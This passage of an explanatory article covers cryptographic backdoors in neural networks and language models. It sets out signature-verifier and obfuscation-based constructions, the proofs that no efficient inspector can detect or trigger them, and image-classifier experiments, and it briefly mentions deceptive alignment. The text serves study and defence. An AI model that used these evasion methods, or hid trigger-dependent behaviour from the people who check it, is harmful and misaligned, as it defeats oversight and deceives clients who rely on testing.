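# Cryptographic backdoors in neural networks and language models, and what they imply about ordinary training

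## What a hidden trigger is, and the cryptography used to hide one

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a change that makes the model behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger and normally on almost all others. The trigger is an input, or a feature of one, that switches on the hidden behaviour. For years, security researchers planted backdoors in neural networks by trial and error and devised new tricks to get past each new detector. In 2022 cryptographers began to prove that no efficient test can find certain backdoors, provided that standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Work in 2024 extended the method to language models. All these backdoors are deliberate, but they bear on whether ordinary training could produce a hidden trigger that nobody intended. One such possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can behave differently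 later.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with a bank that wants to automate its loan approvals. The bank hires a consultancy to build a model that predicts whether an applicant will default, and the model performs well when the bank tests it on past applications. But the consultancy has planted a mechanism by which a slight change to any applicant's record gets the loan approved, whatever the honest model would have decided. It can then sell guaranteed approvals by telling customers how to slightly adjust their stated salary or address. The bank's test won't detect this, because a sample of ordinary applications will almost never include a triggered one. The example goes back to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022),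 in which a fictional provider named Snoogle tells customers which of the lowest-order bits of the loan amount to change.

### Planting and activating

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor formally as a pair of efficient algorithms. The first, Backdoor, produces a model $\tilde h$ together with a secret key $bk$. The second, Activate, takes any input $x$ and the key, and returns an altered input $x'$ that lies close to $x$ and flips the model's answer. For a classifier that answers +1 or −1, the requirement is

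$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \|x - x'\| \le \gamma, \quad\text{where } x' = \mathrm{Activate}(x; bk).$$

The bound $\gamma$ on the size of the change matters because a customer who had to submit a completely different application would gain nothing. Even in ordinary neural networks, small changes to some inputs cause misclassification, and researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. Anyone may find those by chance, but a planted backdoor gives its owner a systematic way to alter inputs, and a good one is useless without the key.

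The simplest design uses a password. Kalavasis and colleagues describe a model that checks whether the lowest-order bits of the input contain a fixed string. If they do, the model outputs whatever answer the neighbouring bits specify. Otherwise, it outputs its normal answer. This works and doesn't reduce accuracy, but it is a poor backdoor because anyone who reads the code can see the check and the password, and can then trigger the backdoor on any input.

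### What an inspector can find

How well a backdoor hides depends on what the inspector has in hand. With black-box access, the inspector can only query the model and look at its answers. With white-box access, the inspector has the full architecture and weights. (Elsewhere in the security literature these two terms often describe what the attacker can see. Here they describe the defender's view.)

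A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly made one, under the stated kind of access. Making this exact takes some care, because training is random: the starting weights and the order of the data vary from run to run. An honest training procedure therefore yields a whole distribution of clean models, the honest reference, and Backdoor yields another distribution. Undetectability means that the two are computationally indistinguishable. Write $P$ and $Q$ for the distributions and $A$ for a test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. Then every $A$ that runs in polynomial time must satisfy

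$$\left|\Pr_{Z\sim P}[A(Z)=1] - \Pr_{Z\sim Q}[A(Z)=1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

The left side is the test's advantage over blind guessing. The designer sets the security parameter $\lambda$, which controls the length of the keys. "Polynomial time" means a running time below some fixed power of $\lambda$. A quantity is negligible if, for every constant $c$, it stays below $1/\lambda^c$ once $\lambda$ is large enough. For example, $2^{-\lambda}$ is negligible, but $1/\lambda^{10}$ is not.

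An undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, because measuring accuracy would then distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. Triggered inputs must therefore be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. Undetectability also depends on the clean models used for comparison. A network full of unexplained machinery may be undetectable among clean networks that contain similar machinery, but easy to detect among clean networks that do not.

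Some proofs show the stronger property that two distributions are statistically close, meaning that even an algorithm with unlimited computing time can barely distinguish them. Total variation distance, $\tfrac12\sum_z |P(z)-Q(z)|$, measures this closeness and equals the largest advantage any test could achieve. Most of cryptography uses distributions that are far apart by this measure but that no practical algorithm can distinguish.

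### Visible, and still impossible to trigger

The password design has an easy repair, which relies on the most basic object in cryptography. A one-way function $f$ is easy to compute and hard to invert. If someone picks a random string $s$ and publishes $f(s)$, no efficient algorithm $A$ finds any string that $f$ maps to the same value, except with negligible probability:

$$\Pr_s\left[f(A(f(s))) = f(s)\right] \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

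Suppose the consultancy picks a random password $s$ and stores only $y = f(s)$ in the model. The model applies $f$ to the low-order bits of each application and overrides its normal answer when the result equals $y$. (Login systems protect stored passwords on the same principle.) An engineer at the bank who reads the code will immediately spot the comparison and know roughly what it is for. But to trigger the override, the engineer needs bits $z$ with $f(z) = y$, and finding them requires inverting $f$.

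This backdoor is visible but unelicitable, meaning that no efficient search finds an input that triggers the hidden behaviour, even if the searcher can see that a backdoor may exist. Goldwasser and colleagues prove the same of their signature-based design, where an inspector with the complete description of the model still cannot find one input on which it differs from the original. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains that looking inside the model may reveal the backdoor but does not let anyone reverse-engineer the mechanism. An engineer who has found the comparison can therefore reject the model or remove the comparison, but a tester who looks for bad behaviour by trying inputs will find nothing, however long they search.

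The repaired password still has a weakness, because anyone who sees an application with $s$ written into its low-order bits can copy $s$ into another. With a non-replicable backdoor, seeing many triggered inputs does not help anyone without the key make a new one. The formal definition compares an attacker who holds only the model with one who can also submit polynomially many inputs to Activate and study the triggered versions that come back. The backdoor is non-replicable if this extra access raises the chance of producing a new triggered input by no more than a negligible amount. Goldwasser and colleagues made the definition comparative because a model may have natural adversarial examples that anybody could find, and no backdoor could prevent that. They also bar the attacker from handing back a triggered input it has already received, since it could otherwise pick an ordinary point close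 to that input and present the two as a new pair.

Digital signatures supply what non-replicability needs. A signature scheme has three algorithms. Gen creates a secret signing key $sk$ and a public verification key $vk$; Sign uses $sk$ to compute a signature $\sigma$ on a message $m$; Verify uses $vk$ to accept or reject the pair. The security condition is that a forger who holds $vk$, and who has obtained signatures on any messages it chose, still cannot produce a new valid pair $(m^*, \sigma^*)$:

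$$\Pr\left[\mathrm{Verify}(vk, m^*, \sigma^*) = \text{accept}\right] \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

A digital signature is valid only for the message it signs. If the trigger for a loan application is a signature on that application's contents, copying the signature onto a different application does not activate the backdoor. Digital signatures require no assumption beyond the existence of one-way functions.

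### Why a hard puzzle is not enough

A white-box inspector can still see that the model contains a check and may reject it for that alone. To defeat this inspector, the maker has to hide whether the check can ever succeed. One option is to use the satisfiability problem, in which the input is a logical formula in true-or-false variables and the task is to decide whether some assignment of values makes it true. No known efficient algorithm solves every case. A malicious maker could build in a satisfiable formula and use a satisfying assignment as the key, while an honest maker's model would contain an unsatisfiable formula and so have no backdoor. Telling the two models apart seems as hard as solving the satisfiability problem.

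Kalavasis and colleagues present this plan as a strawman and explain why it fails. Any fixed satisfiable formula has a solution $y$, so there is a very fast test that substitutes $y$ into the formula in the model and reports a backdoor if the result is true. This test exists even if nobody knows $y$, and undetectability has to hold against every efficient test. The hardness of satisfiability is a much weaker condition, because it means only that no single efficient algorithm solves all formulas. Most formulas could still be easy to solve, including those that a maker can generate together with their solutions.

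What the maker needs is average-case hardness, meaning a puzzle drawn at random that defeats any given test with overwhelming probability. Satisfiability is not known to have this property. A pseudorandom generator has it by definition. It stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. For a generator PRG that turns $\lambda$ bits into $2\lambda$ bits,

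$$\left|\Pr_{s}[A(\mathrm{PRG}(s))=1] - \Pr_{r}[A(r)=1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda),$$

where $s$ is a random seed and $r$ is a random string of the full length. Such generators, too, exist if one-way functions do.

The model can instead contain a string $r$ in place of the formula, with a check that passes when some bits $z$ of the input satisfy $\mathrm{PRG}(z) = r$. A malicious maker computes $r$ from a secret seed, which becomes the key. An honest maker picks $r$ at random, and then almost certainly no input can pass the check, because the generator has at most $2^\lambda$ outputs among $2^{2\lambda}$ possible strings, so a random $r$ is reachable with probability at most $2^{-\lambda}$. An inspector who reads $r$ cannot tell which maker produced it. Building a guessed solution into the test no longer works either, because a guess made in advance matches a randomly chosen seed only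 with negligible probability.

The distributions of the two kinds of string are nonetheless almost as far apart statistically as possible. A computer with unlimited time could try every seed to see whether any gives $r$. The secrecy depends entirely on how much computation that search takes.

### Obfuscation

The last tool, obfuscation, hides the check itself. It rewrites a program so that the program still runs correctly but no longer reveals how it works. Ideally, a person holding the rewritten program would learn nothing beyond what they could learn by querying it. *Obfuscation* (2026), an explanatory essay by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, recounts why cryptographers gave up on that ideal. A 2001 result showed that no method achieves it for all programs, because someone who has a program's code can always do something that a mere user cannot, such as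 feeding the program its own code.

Researchers settled on a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. It is a procedure that rewrites programs so that the rewritten forms of two same-size programs with identical behaviour cannot be told apart efficiently. Cryptographers state it for circuits, which are programs laid out as networks of AND, OR and NOT gates:

$$|C_0| = |C_1| \text{ and } C_0(x) = C_1(x) \text{ for all } x \;\Longrightarrow\; iO(C_0) \approx_c iO(C_1),$$

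where $\approx_c$ stands for computational indistinguishability. One program might compute $(x+1)^2$ and another $x^2+2x+1$, with some padding to make their lengths equal. After obfuscation, nobody can efficiently work out which of the two formulas the programmer wrote.

The iO guarantee covers only programs that agree on every input, and a backdoored model differs from its clean original on some inputs. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues judged that iO was not strong enough to yield white-box undetectability. Kalavasis and colleagues achieved it in 2024 by combining iO with a pseudorandom generator, but their result compares backdoored models with clean models that are also obfuscated.

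For a long time, cryptographers were unsure whether iO exists. Earlier candidates relied on assumptions invented for the purpose, and other cryptographers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, built iO from four assumptions that had long been studied outside obfuscation. One of them, learning with errors, is roughly the assumption that linear equations are hard to solve with a little noise in each. Given a random matrix $\mathbf A$, a secret vector $\mathbf s$ and a vector $\mathbf e$ of small random errors, no efficient algorithm should be able to distinguish the pair $(\mathbf A,\ \mathbf s\mathbf A + \mathbf e \bmod p)$ from $\mathbf A$ paired with a random vector. A second assumption concerns equations where errors are rare but large. The other two concern a very simple kind of pseudorandom generator and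 a problem in algebraic groups. The construction needs all four to hold even against attackers who run for much longer than polynomial time.

iO is still too slow to run in practice. Buterin puts the running time of the provably secure schemes somewhere above $\lambda^{10}$, with $\lambda$ usually 100 or 120, and says in *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) that a run would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. In *Diamond iO* (2025, last revised June 2026), Suegami, Bottazzi and Park estimate that their scheme speeds up one slow step at least $2^{118}$-fold, but the speedup relies on a new, less tested assumption, and they still describe iO as "far from practical". So a backdoor that depends on iO provably exists under assumptions, but for now nobody can build one at a useful size.

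The assumptions remain unproved, and no one has proved even that one-way functions exist. Learning with errors belongs to lattice cryptography, and in November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack, found with AI, on certain structured lattice problems. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the work does not improve attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. Jain and colleagues use the unstructured version of learning with errors. Goldwasser (2026) interprets the evidence the same way in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, though she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

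### What a language model computes

The loan model returns one decision per application. A language model takes a window of $k$ tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability distribution over the next token. To write text, a program draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the window and runs the model again. A prompt has no low-order bits to hide a password in, so a trigger for a language model has to be in the wording itself.

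## A signature check added to a working model

Unlike prompts, loan records and photographs have spare low-order bits, and the first construction of Goldwasser and colleagues uses them to carry a digital signature. The malicious trainer starts from any finished classifier and adds a signature verifier that runs beside it. When an input contains a valid signature, the verifier overrides the classifier's answer. The trainer doesn't need the training data and doesn't change the classifier itself.

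### From a checksum to a signature

A version without any cryptography shows the mechanics. Divide the $d$ coordinates of an input into $n$ groups $I_1,\dots,I_n$, and pick a secret string $v$ of $n$ random bits. Let $\mathrm{sgn}(x_j)$ be 1 if a coordinate is non-negative and 0 otherwise, and let $\oplus$ record whether a sum of bits is odd. The check passes when every group produces the right bit:

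$$c(x) = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\bigoplus_{j\in I_i}\mathrm{sgn}(x_j) = v_i\Big).$$

If an input passes the signature check, the network outputs the sign of one coordinate chosen in advance. Otherwise it gives its normal answer. Someone who knows $v$ can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate in each group, and one more flip selects the answer.

An input chosen without knowledge of $v$ passes with probability $2^{-n}$, so a tester who makes $q$ queries has at most a $q/2^n$ chance of triggering the override. Even the checksum therefore defeats a black-box tester, without relying on any unproved assumption. But anyone who can inspect the network can read $v$, as with the plain password, and anyone who collects enough triggered inputs can work it out.

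The full construction replaces $v$ with a pair of signature keys. It treats each input as three parts: a message $w$, a single bit $y$, and $n$ bits $\sigma$ in the place where a signature would go. The trainer puts the verification key $vk$ into the model and keeps the signing key $sk$ as the backdoor key. If $h$ is the original classifier, the backdoored one is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(vk,(w,y),\sigma)=\text{accept},\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

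To trigger the backdoor on a loan application, Activate sets $y$ to 0 for the answer +1 or to 1 for −1, computes the signature $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk,(w,y))$, and writes $y$ and $\sigma$ into the application. This changes at most $n+1$ bits, a Euclidean distance of at most $\sqrt{n+1}$, and leaves the rest of the application, $w$, as the customer filled it in. Because the signature covers $y$ as well as $w$, nobody can turn a signed approval into a signed refusal without the key.

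### Why testing finds nothing

The two models give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who can only send queries must find such an input to see any difference.

The proof turns any successful tester into a forger. Suppose that a tester $T$ did find valid signatures with more than negligible probability. A forger who holds only $vk$ could train $h$ in the ordinary way, attach the verifier, and run $T$ on the result. The forger would pass each of $T$'s queries through Verify, and the first one accepted would be a forged signature. For a secure signature scheme, then,

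$$\left|\Pr[T^{\tilde h}=1]-\Pr[T^{h}=1]\right| \le \Pr[T \text{ queries a valid signature}] \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda),$$

where $T^{h}$ means that $T$ runs with query access to $h$.

This argument also holds when the model is open, because the forger built the whole backdoored model from public material and could have given $T$ the complete description. So even with all the weights, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which the models differ.

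Accuracy is unchanged for the same reason. Drawing an application at random from the bank's ordinary data is an efficient procedure, so it almost never produces a valid signature.

Proving non-replicability takes one more step, because the attacker may now query Activate for triggered versions of as many inputs as it likes. No new input it then produces can contain a valid signature, since that would be a forgery. This requires a signature scheme in which even a second signature on an already signed message counts as a forgery. Otherwise, the attacker could slightly alter an old trigger and present it as new. If the attacker's new input still flips the model's answer, it must be a natural adversarial example of the original classifier.

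The proof must still show that the triggered samples did not help the attacker find that example. Goldwasser and colleagues consider someone who has the model but no samples. This person generates a new key pair, copies the model, replaces the copy's verification key with the new one, and runs the attacker on the copy. They use the new signing key to produce every sample the attacker requests. The resulting adversarial example does not depend on either key, so it also works on the original model. This person has therefore found an adversarial example without the original triggered samples.

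The theorem holds for every training procedure, including one that produces classifiers with no natural adversarial examples. Adding the verifier to such a classifier gives every input a close neighbour with the opposite answer, but no efficient search can find one, so the model will look perfectly robust to a client who tests it.

### What a reader of the weights learns

Someone who inspects the model's internals will find the verifier. Michael Kim, one of the four authors, told Quanta Magazine that it could be a separate piece of Python code attached to the network. It can also be built into the network, because simple threshold units can implement any logical circuit. For one lattice-based signature scheme, the check is a set of linear equations in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Units that compute a sine handle the wrapping, and the resulting verifier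 is only four layers deep. Goldwasser and colleagues think it would look more natural than an arbitrary circuit, but they could not prove it undetectable in any white-box sense.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes the verification logic as "easily discoverable through white-box inspection", which is true if the inspector knows to look for it. In a user study cited in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey of backdoors built into a network's structure, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an extra branch that the experimenters had inserted. Automated scanners also look for such branches. One has flagged suspicious structures in models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, though no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger them.

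An inspector who finds the verifier can use its verification key to recognise every triggered input, so the bank could leave the backdoor in place and record who uses it. The inspector can also delete the verifier, or edit the model so that the check always passes and watch what the override does. But the inspector still can't produce an input that triggers the unedited model, because that requires the signing key. Like the repaired password, this backdoor is detectable but unelicitable. According to Eggen and colleagues, Draguns and co-authors claimed in 2024 that their hand-built cryptographic circuits in transformers, the networks behind language models, are unelicitable by any efficient adversary with white-box access, but these circuits fall short of full white-box undetectability.

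To hide the verifier itself, an attacker must either obfuscate it or use a different kind of backdoor, planted in a network's random weights. Kalavasis and colleagues later combined obfuscation with signatures.

The trainer also has to write the verifier into the model directly. Attackers install many ordinary backdoors by tampering with training examples, which is called data poisoning. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoned labels alone cannot install a check that is computationally hard to learn from examples, and classifies the signature construction as a direct modification of the model.

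### Fine-tuning and added noise

A client who never inspects the weights may still fine-tune the model. Gradient descent changes each weight according to how much a small change in it would affect the model's errors. The verifier rejects every input the client has. If the verifier ends in a unit with a sharp threshold, a small change to one of its weights does not change the rejection, so the computed effect is zero. Gradient descent therefore does not change the verifier, while the classifier beside it still learns normally.

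Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a much broader result. Anyone can make a network immune to gradient descent, on any objective, by rebuilding it as three copies of itself whose outputs go to a majority vote. Changing a single weight affects at most one vote, so every gradient is zero. This seems of limited use for protecting a backdoor, because a client would soon notice that fine-tuning had no effect.

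Childress and colleagues describe an experiment by Langford and co-authors which suggests that a backdoor in the architecture can survive far harsher treatment. Langford's group reset all of a network's weights and retrained it on clean images. The architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, against less than 2% for a conventional backdoor stored in the weights. A signature verifier would survive a reset only if its key were part of the fixed architecture, because the reset would erase a key stored in the weights.

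Random noise is more promising as a defence, since a single wrong bit makes a signature invalid. The client can run the model on several noisy copies of each input and average the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this neutralises any backdoor whose changes to the input are much smaller than the noise, regardless of the model's internal structure. However, the model's accuracy falls as the noise grows. A trainer who knows the noise level in advance can also use an error-correcting code to spread the signature over more of the input, so that the verifier can recover it from a damaged copy.

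### A working version for images

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built the construction for image classifiers. The attacker hides a message and its signature in the lowest-order bits of the pixels, where the eye cannot see them. Before classification, a decoder extracts both and passes them to a verifier, which is a program separate from the neural network. The message includes the image's true label, so the override can always choose a wrong label.

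The attack was tested with ResNet-18, a standard image network, on two public datasets, CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger pictures in a thousand. The clean models correctly classified 92.26% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 80.11% of the ImageNet ones. When the signature was present but in the wrong place, accuracy was 92.29% and 80.11%. With a valid signature in the right place, it fell to 0.80% and 1.03%. These results confirm that the override works as designed, but they don't test its security, which depends on the signature scheme.

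Signature size was a practical constraint. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, produces 512-bit signatures, which fit into the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture. Signatures from Dilithium2, a newer lattice-based scheme, take up about 19,000 bits and fit only into the ImageNet pictures. The US standards agency NIST adopted a version of Dilithium in 2024 under the name ML-DSA, and Dang, Lichtinger and colleagues (2024) describe it as believed secure even against large quantum computers. That judgement predates the November 2026 quantum attack on certain structured lattice problems, and ML-DSA also uses structured lattices. The backdoor doesn't depend on this scheme, so a trainer could switch to another.

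Speed was a bigger problem. With Dilithium2 on ImageNet, decoding the message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as ResNet-18 needed to classify a clean picture. The ratio was lower for larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues expect that parallel decoding would reduce it. The proof of black-box undetectability assumes a tester who sees only the model's answers, but a client who also timed them might well become suspicious.

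A more serious gap between this version and the theorem is that the signature covers only a message chosen by the attacker and the image's label, not the rest of the picture. Someone with one triggered image could copy the message and signature into the same pixels of another image, and the verifier would accept them. In the original construction, the signature covers everything else in the input, which prevents such copying. Ngo and colleagues repeat the proof of non-replicability, but it does not apply to the attack as they describe it.

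### Ownership, access and leaks

A model's owner can use the same verifier. In the watermarking scheme of Ngo and colleagues, the owner prepares 100 pictures of handwritten digits with deliberately wrong labels and signs each one. If a rival's service returns those wrong labels only when an auditor supplies the signatures, the rival is running the owner's model. A second scheme controls access by giving useless answers to users without a valid key. To trace leaks, the owner gives each customer a copy that answers the test pictures with its own set of labels, so the owner can identify which customer a leaked copy came from.

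| Use | What the test measured | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Agreement with the owner's labels, with valid signatures / without | 100% / 14% | 100% / 0% |
| Access control | Ordinary accuracy, with a valid key / without | 92.26% / 9.91% | 80.11% / 0.09% |
| Tracing leaks | Agreement with the customer's own labels / another customer's (average) | 100% / 10.04% | 100% / 0.10% |

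Without a key, ordinary accuracy is about the same as random guessing. In a simulation with 100 customers, no copy matched another customer's labels on more than 23% of the pictures for CIFAR-10 or 2% for ImageNet, so the tracing would be unlikely to identify the wrong customer.

The watermark is the least convincing of these uses. Since the verifier is separate from the classifier, retraining the classifier cannot damage it, which Ngo and colleagues count as an advantage. But the thief they imagine obtains the model's files through malware or an insider, and can delete the verifier. Their guarantees cover only adversaries with black-box access, a limit they acknowledge. They also note that the watermark does not protect against someone who trains an imitation on the model's answers. Tracing leaked copies is also vulnerable to deletion of the verifier.

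Access control suits the assumptions better, because users of a hosted model can only query it. In this scheme, though, users send their secret signing key with the query, whereas a signer would normally send only the signature.

Other researchers have tried to keep the benefit without a removable part. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that a secret hidden in a network's random first layer could prove who trained it. *LoRo-Mark* (2026) watermarks AI agents using an idea from the 2022 work, that only a key holder can control the model's behaviour. It needs a new protocol because agents plan over many steps and call outside tools, so a construction made for single classifications does not carry over directly.

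## Obfuscated neural networks with a secret trigger

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) alone can't hide a signature check from someone who reads the weights, because a model with the check still differs from the clean original on some inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues solve this by adding a second check built from a pseudorandom generator. Their backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable, and it works on classifiers trained by any procedure, as long as honest makers obfuscate their models too.

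### One extra step

Kalavasis and colleagues assume that an honest maker produces a model in four steps, which they call the honest obfuscated pipeline:

1. Train a neural network $f$ by any method.
2. Convert $f$ into a Boolean circuit $C$.
3. Obfuscate $C$ with iO.
4. Convert the obfuscated circuit back into a neural network $\tilde f$.

A dishonest maker does the same but adds a backdoor to $C$ between steps 2 and 3. The two conversions are necessary because iO works on circuits, which take bits, while a neural network takes real numbers.

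The dishonest maker needs only the finished network, so a contractor hired only to obfuscate another company's model could plant the backdoor without seeing the training data.

Kalavasis and colleagues give two reasons for an honest company to obfuscate its model. Competitors could copy the design from open weights, and weights can leak personal information from the training data. They compare obfuscation to Microsoft shipping Office as machine code without the source. With good obfuscation, a company could also let customers run the model on their own computers, which would save it the cost of answering their queries. This argument relies on the ideal kind of obfuscation, which no method achieves for all programs. iO hides any secret that some other obfuscator could hide, but a particular trade secret may not be among them.

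The first version of the work, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Learning and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024), made the assumption less prominent by building obfuscation into its definition of undetectability. It compared the backdoored network with the same network after a harmless pass through the obfuscator. The revision returned to the 2022 definition, stated the pipeline assumption explicitly and added "obfuscated" to the title.

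### Two checks in the low-order digits

To convert a network into a circuit, the maker scales every input feature to lie between 0 and 1 and keeps its first $k$ binary digits. If the bank's salary field runs from $0 to $200,000, a salary of $130,000 becomes 0.65, which is 0.1010011001… in binary. The first 10 digits determine the salary to within $200, and the first 20 determine it to within 20 cents.

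Theorem 3.6 of Kalavasis and colleagues bounds the error from dropping the other digits. It applies to an $L$-Lipschitz network, meaning one whose output changes by at most $L\delta$ when no input coordinate changes by more than $\delta$. Write $T_k$ for the operation that keeps $k$ digits of each coordinate and $T^{-1}$ for the one that turns output bits back into a number. Then

$$\left|f(x) - T^{-1}(C(T_k(x)))\right| \le \frac{L}{2^k}.$$

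With $L = 10$ and $k = 20$, the circuit's score differs from the network's by less than 0.00001. The circuit's size is polynomial in the size of the network and the number of digits.

The dishonest maker divides the digits of each coordinate. The first $k'$ digits together form $x_C$, the content of the application. The remaining $k-k'$ digits hardly affect the score, so they can carry the trigger. Some form a string $x_{PRG}$, which should hold a secret seed, and others form $x_S$, which should hold a signature.

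The maker draws a random seed $s^*$, applies the pseudorandom generator PRG to it, and stores the result in the circuit. The maker also creates a signing key $sk$ and a verification key $pk$. The backdoored circuit is

$$\tilde C(x)=\begin{cases}\hat C(x_C) & \text{if } \mathrm{PRG}(x_{PRG})=\mathrm{PRG}(s^*) \text{ and } \mathrm{Verify}(pk,x_C,x_S)=\text{accept},\\ C(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

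Here $\hat C$ computes whatever output the maker wants on triggered inputs. For a classifier, it outputs a fixed score $c$, such as 1 for guaranteed approval. For a language model, it is a complete second model. In their main text, Kalavasis and colleagues write $C(x_C)$ in the second line, but this must be a slip, because the original circuit uses all the digits and the proof needs the two circuits to agree exactly on untriggered inputs. Their appendix has $C(x)$.

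To trigger the backdoor, Activate keeps the content digits of an application and overwrites the low-order ones with $s^*$ and $\mathrm{Sign}(sk, x_C)$.

The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable, since a copied seed is useless without a valid signature on the new content. As before, the proof shows that a successful attacker could be used to forge signatures, because the forger can build and obfuscate the whole model with only $pk$.

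The formal claim has a small gap. The signature covers only the content digits, and the circuit ignores every digit beyond the $k$-th, so someone with a triggered application can change one of those later digits and obtain a slightly different input that still works. Taken literally, the definition of non-replicability counts this as a success for the attacker. The gap does little harm, since the new input is the same application with the same content, and a definition that treated the two as one input would not count the change as a success.

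### Three programs that look alike

Theorem 3.2 states that the obfuscated honest circuit and the obfuscated backdoored circuit are computationally indistinguishable. For every polynomial-time test $A$,

$$\left|\Pr[A(iO(C))=1]-\Pr[A(iO(\tilde C))=1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)+\mathrm{negl}(\lambda_1),$$

where $\lambda$ is the security parameter of the obfuscator and $\lambda_1$ is the length of the seed. The proof goes through an intermediate program $C_r$, which is the backdoored circuit with a truly random string $r$ in place of the generator's output. Nobody ever ships this program. With a 128-bit seed and a 256-bit stored string, the three programs are:

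| Program before obfuscation | Stored string | Can any input pass the seed check? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest circuit $C$ | None | There is no check |
| Intermediate circuit $C_r$ | 256 truly random bits | No, except with probability at most $2^{-128}$ |
| Backdoored circuit $\tilde C$ | $\mathrm{PRG}(s^*)$ for a random 128-bit $s^*$ | Yes, with $s^*$ |

Start with the honest circuit and $C_r$. There are $2^{128}$ seeds, about $3.4\times10^{38}$, so the generator has at most that many outputs. There are $2^{256}$ possible strings of 256 bits, about $1.2\times10^{77}$. The chance that a random string is among the outputs is therefore at most

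$$\frac{2^{128}}{2^{256}} = 2^{-128} \approx 2.9\times10^{-39}.$$

If someone had drawn a billion such strings every second since the Big Bang, the chance that even one had a matching seed would be about one in a trillion. So almost certainly no input passes the seed check in $C_r$, the override never runs, and $C_r$ gives the same output as $C$ on every input. iO then guarantees that nobody can efficiently tell the obfuscated forms of $C_r$ and $C$ apart. This step needs no assumption about the generator beyond the lengths of its input and output. The output must be much longer than the input, because a generator that turned 128 bits into 129 could produce up to half of all 129-bit strings, and $C_r$ might then contain a working backdoor half the time.

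The step from $C_r$ to $\tilde C$ changes only the stored string, from truly random bits to an output of the generator. Suppose some test could tell the obfuscated forms of these two circuits apart. Then anyone given a 256-bit string of unknown origin could put it into the circuit, obfuscate the circuit and run the test. The answer would show whether the string came from the generator, which a secure pseudorandom generator rules out. The procedure is efficient because the obfuscator runs in polynomial time.

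A test's total advantage is at most the sum of its advantages over the two steps. Only the $2^{-128}$ contribution has a concrete value. The others are negligible under the assumptions on iO and the generator, but the theorem gives no concrete bound on them at any given key length.

This argument does not depend on the signature. Even a tester with the signing key or the original network $f$ could not tell whether the delivered model had a backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues describe iO as a heavy tool for turning black-box guarantees into white-box ones. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether something weaker than iO would be enough.

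### Checking the proof against the appendix

Their Appendix A uses the same argument, with several small errors. It compares the generator's output with $\mathrm{PRG}(r)$ instead of $r$, which is already twice as long as the generator's input. It gives the lower bound on a probability as $1-2^{\lambda_1}$, which is negative, instead of $1-2^{-\lambda_1}$. The bound in the theorem contains an undefined parameter $\lambda_3$, which the proof shows should be $\lambda$. None of these errors affects the result, and all remain in the version Kalavasis and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

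A more important problem is that the appendix applies iO to $C$ and $C_r$ even though they differ in size. iO's guarantee covers only circuits of equal size, and $C_r$ is larger because it also contains a generator, a verifier and the code for the override. The standard fix is to add idle gates to $C$ until the sizes match, and then the proof works.

But an honest maker has to add those gates too, even though it plants no backdoor, and the four-step pipeline does not mention them. If honest makers obfuscated their circuits without padding, a bank that knew the size of the original network might notice that a backdoored one was too large. For a classifier, the padding only has to cover one generator, one signature verifier and a constant output, which is small compared with a large network.

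### The signing key is not in the model

Kalavasis and colleagues say that obfuscation is essential for non-replicability, because anyone who inspected an unobfuscated network could see the secret signing key $sk$. This appears to be a mistake. The formula for $\tilde C$ contains the public key $pk$, and only Activate uses $sk$, so the maker can keep $sk$ out of the model. The forgery argument also depends on the model not containing $sk$, since the forger has to build the whole backdoored model without it.

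A person reading the unobfuscated circuit would find the verification key, the two checks, the override and the stored string. If the maker stored the generator's output and not the seed, the reader could not recover $s^*$. Even if the maker left $s^*$ in the circuit, the reader would still need a signature to complete the trigger.

Obfuscation makes the backdoor undetectable. Without it, the model would be about as secure as the signature construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, with a backdoor that is easy to spot on inspection but unelicitable and non-replicable.

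### From the circuit back to a network

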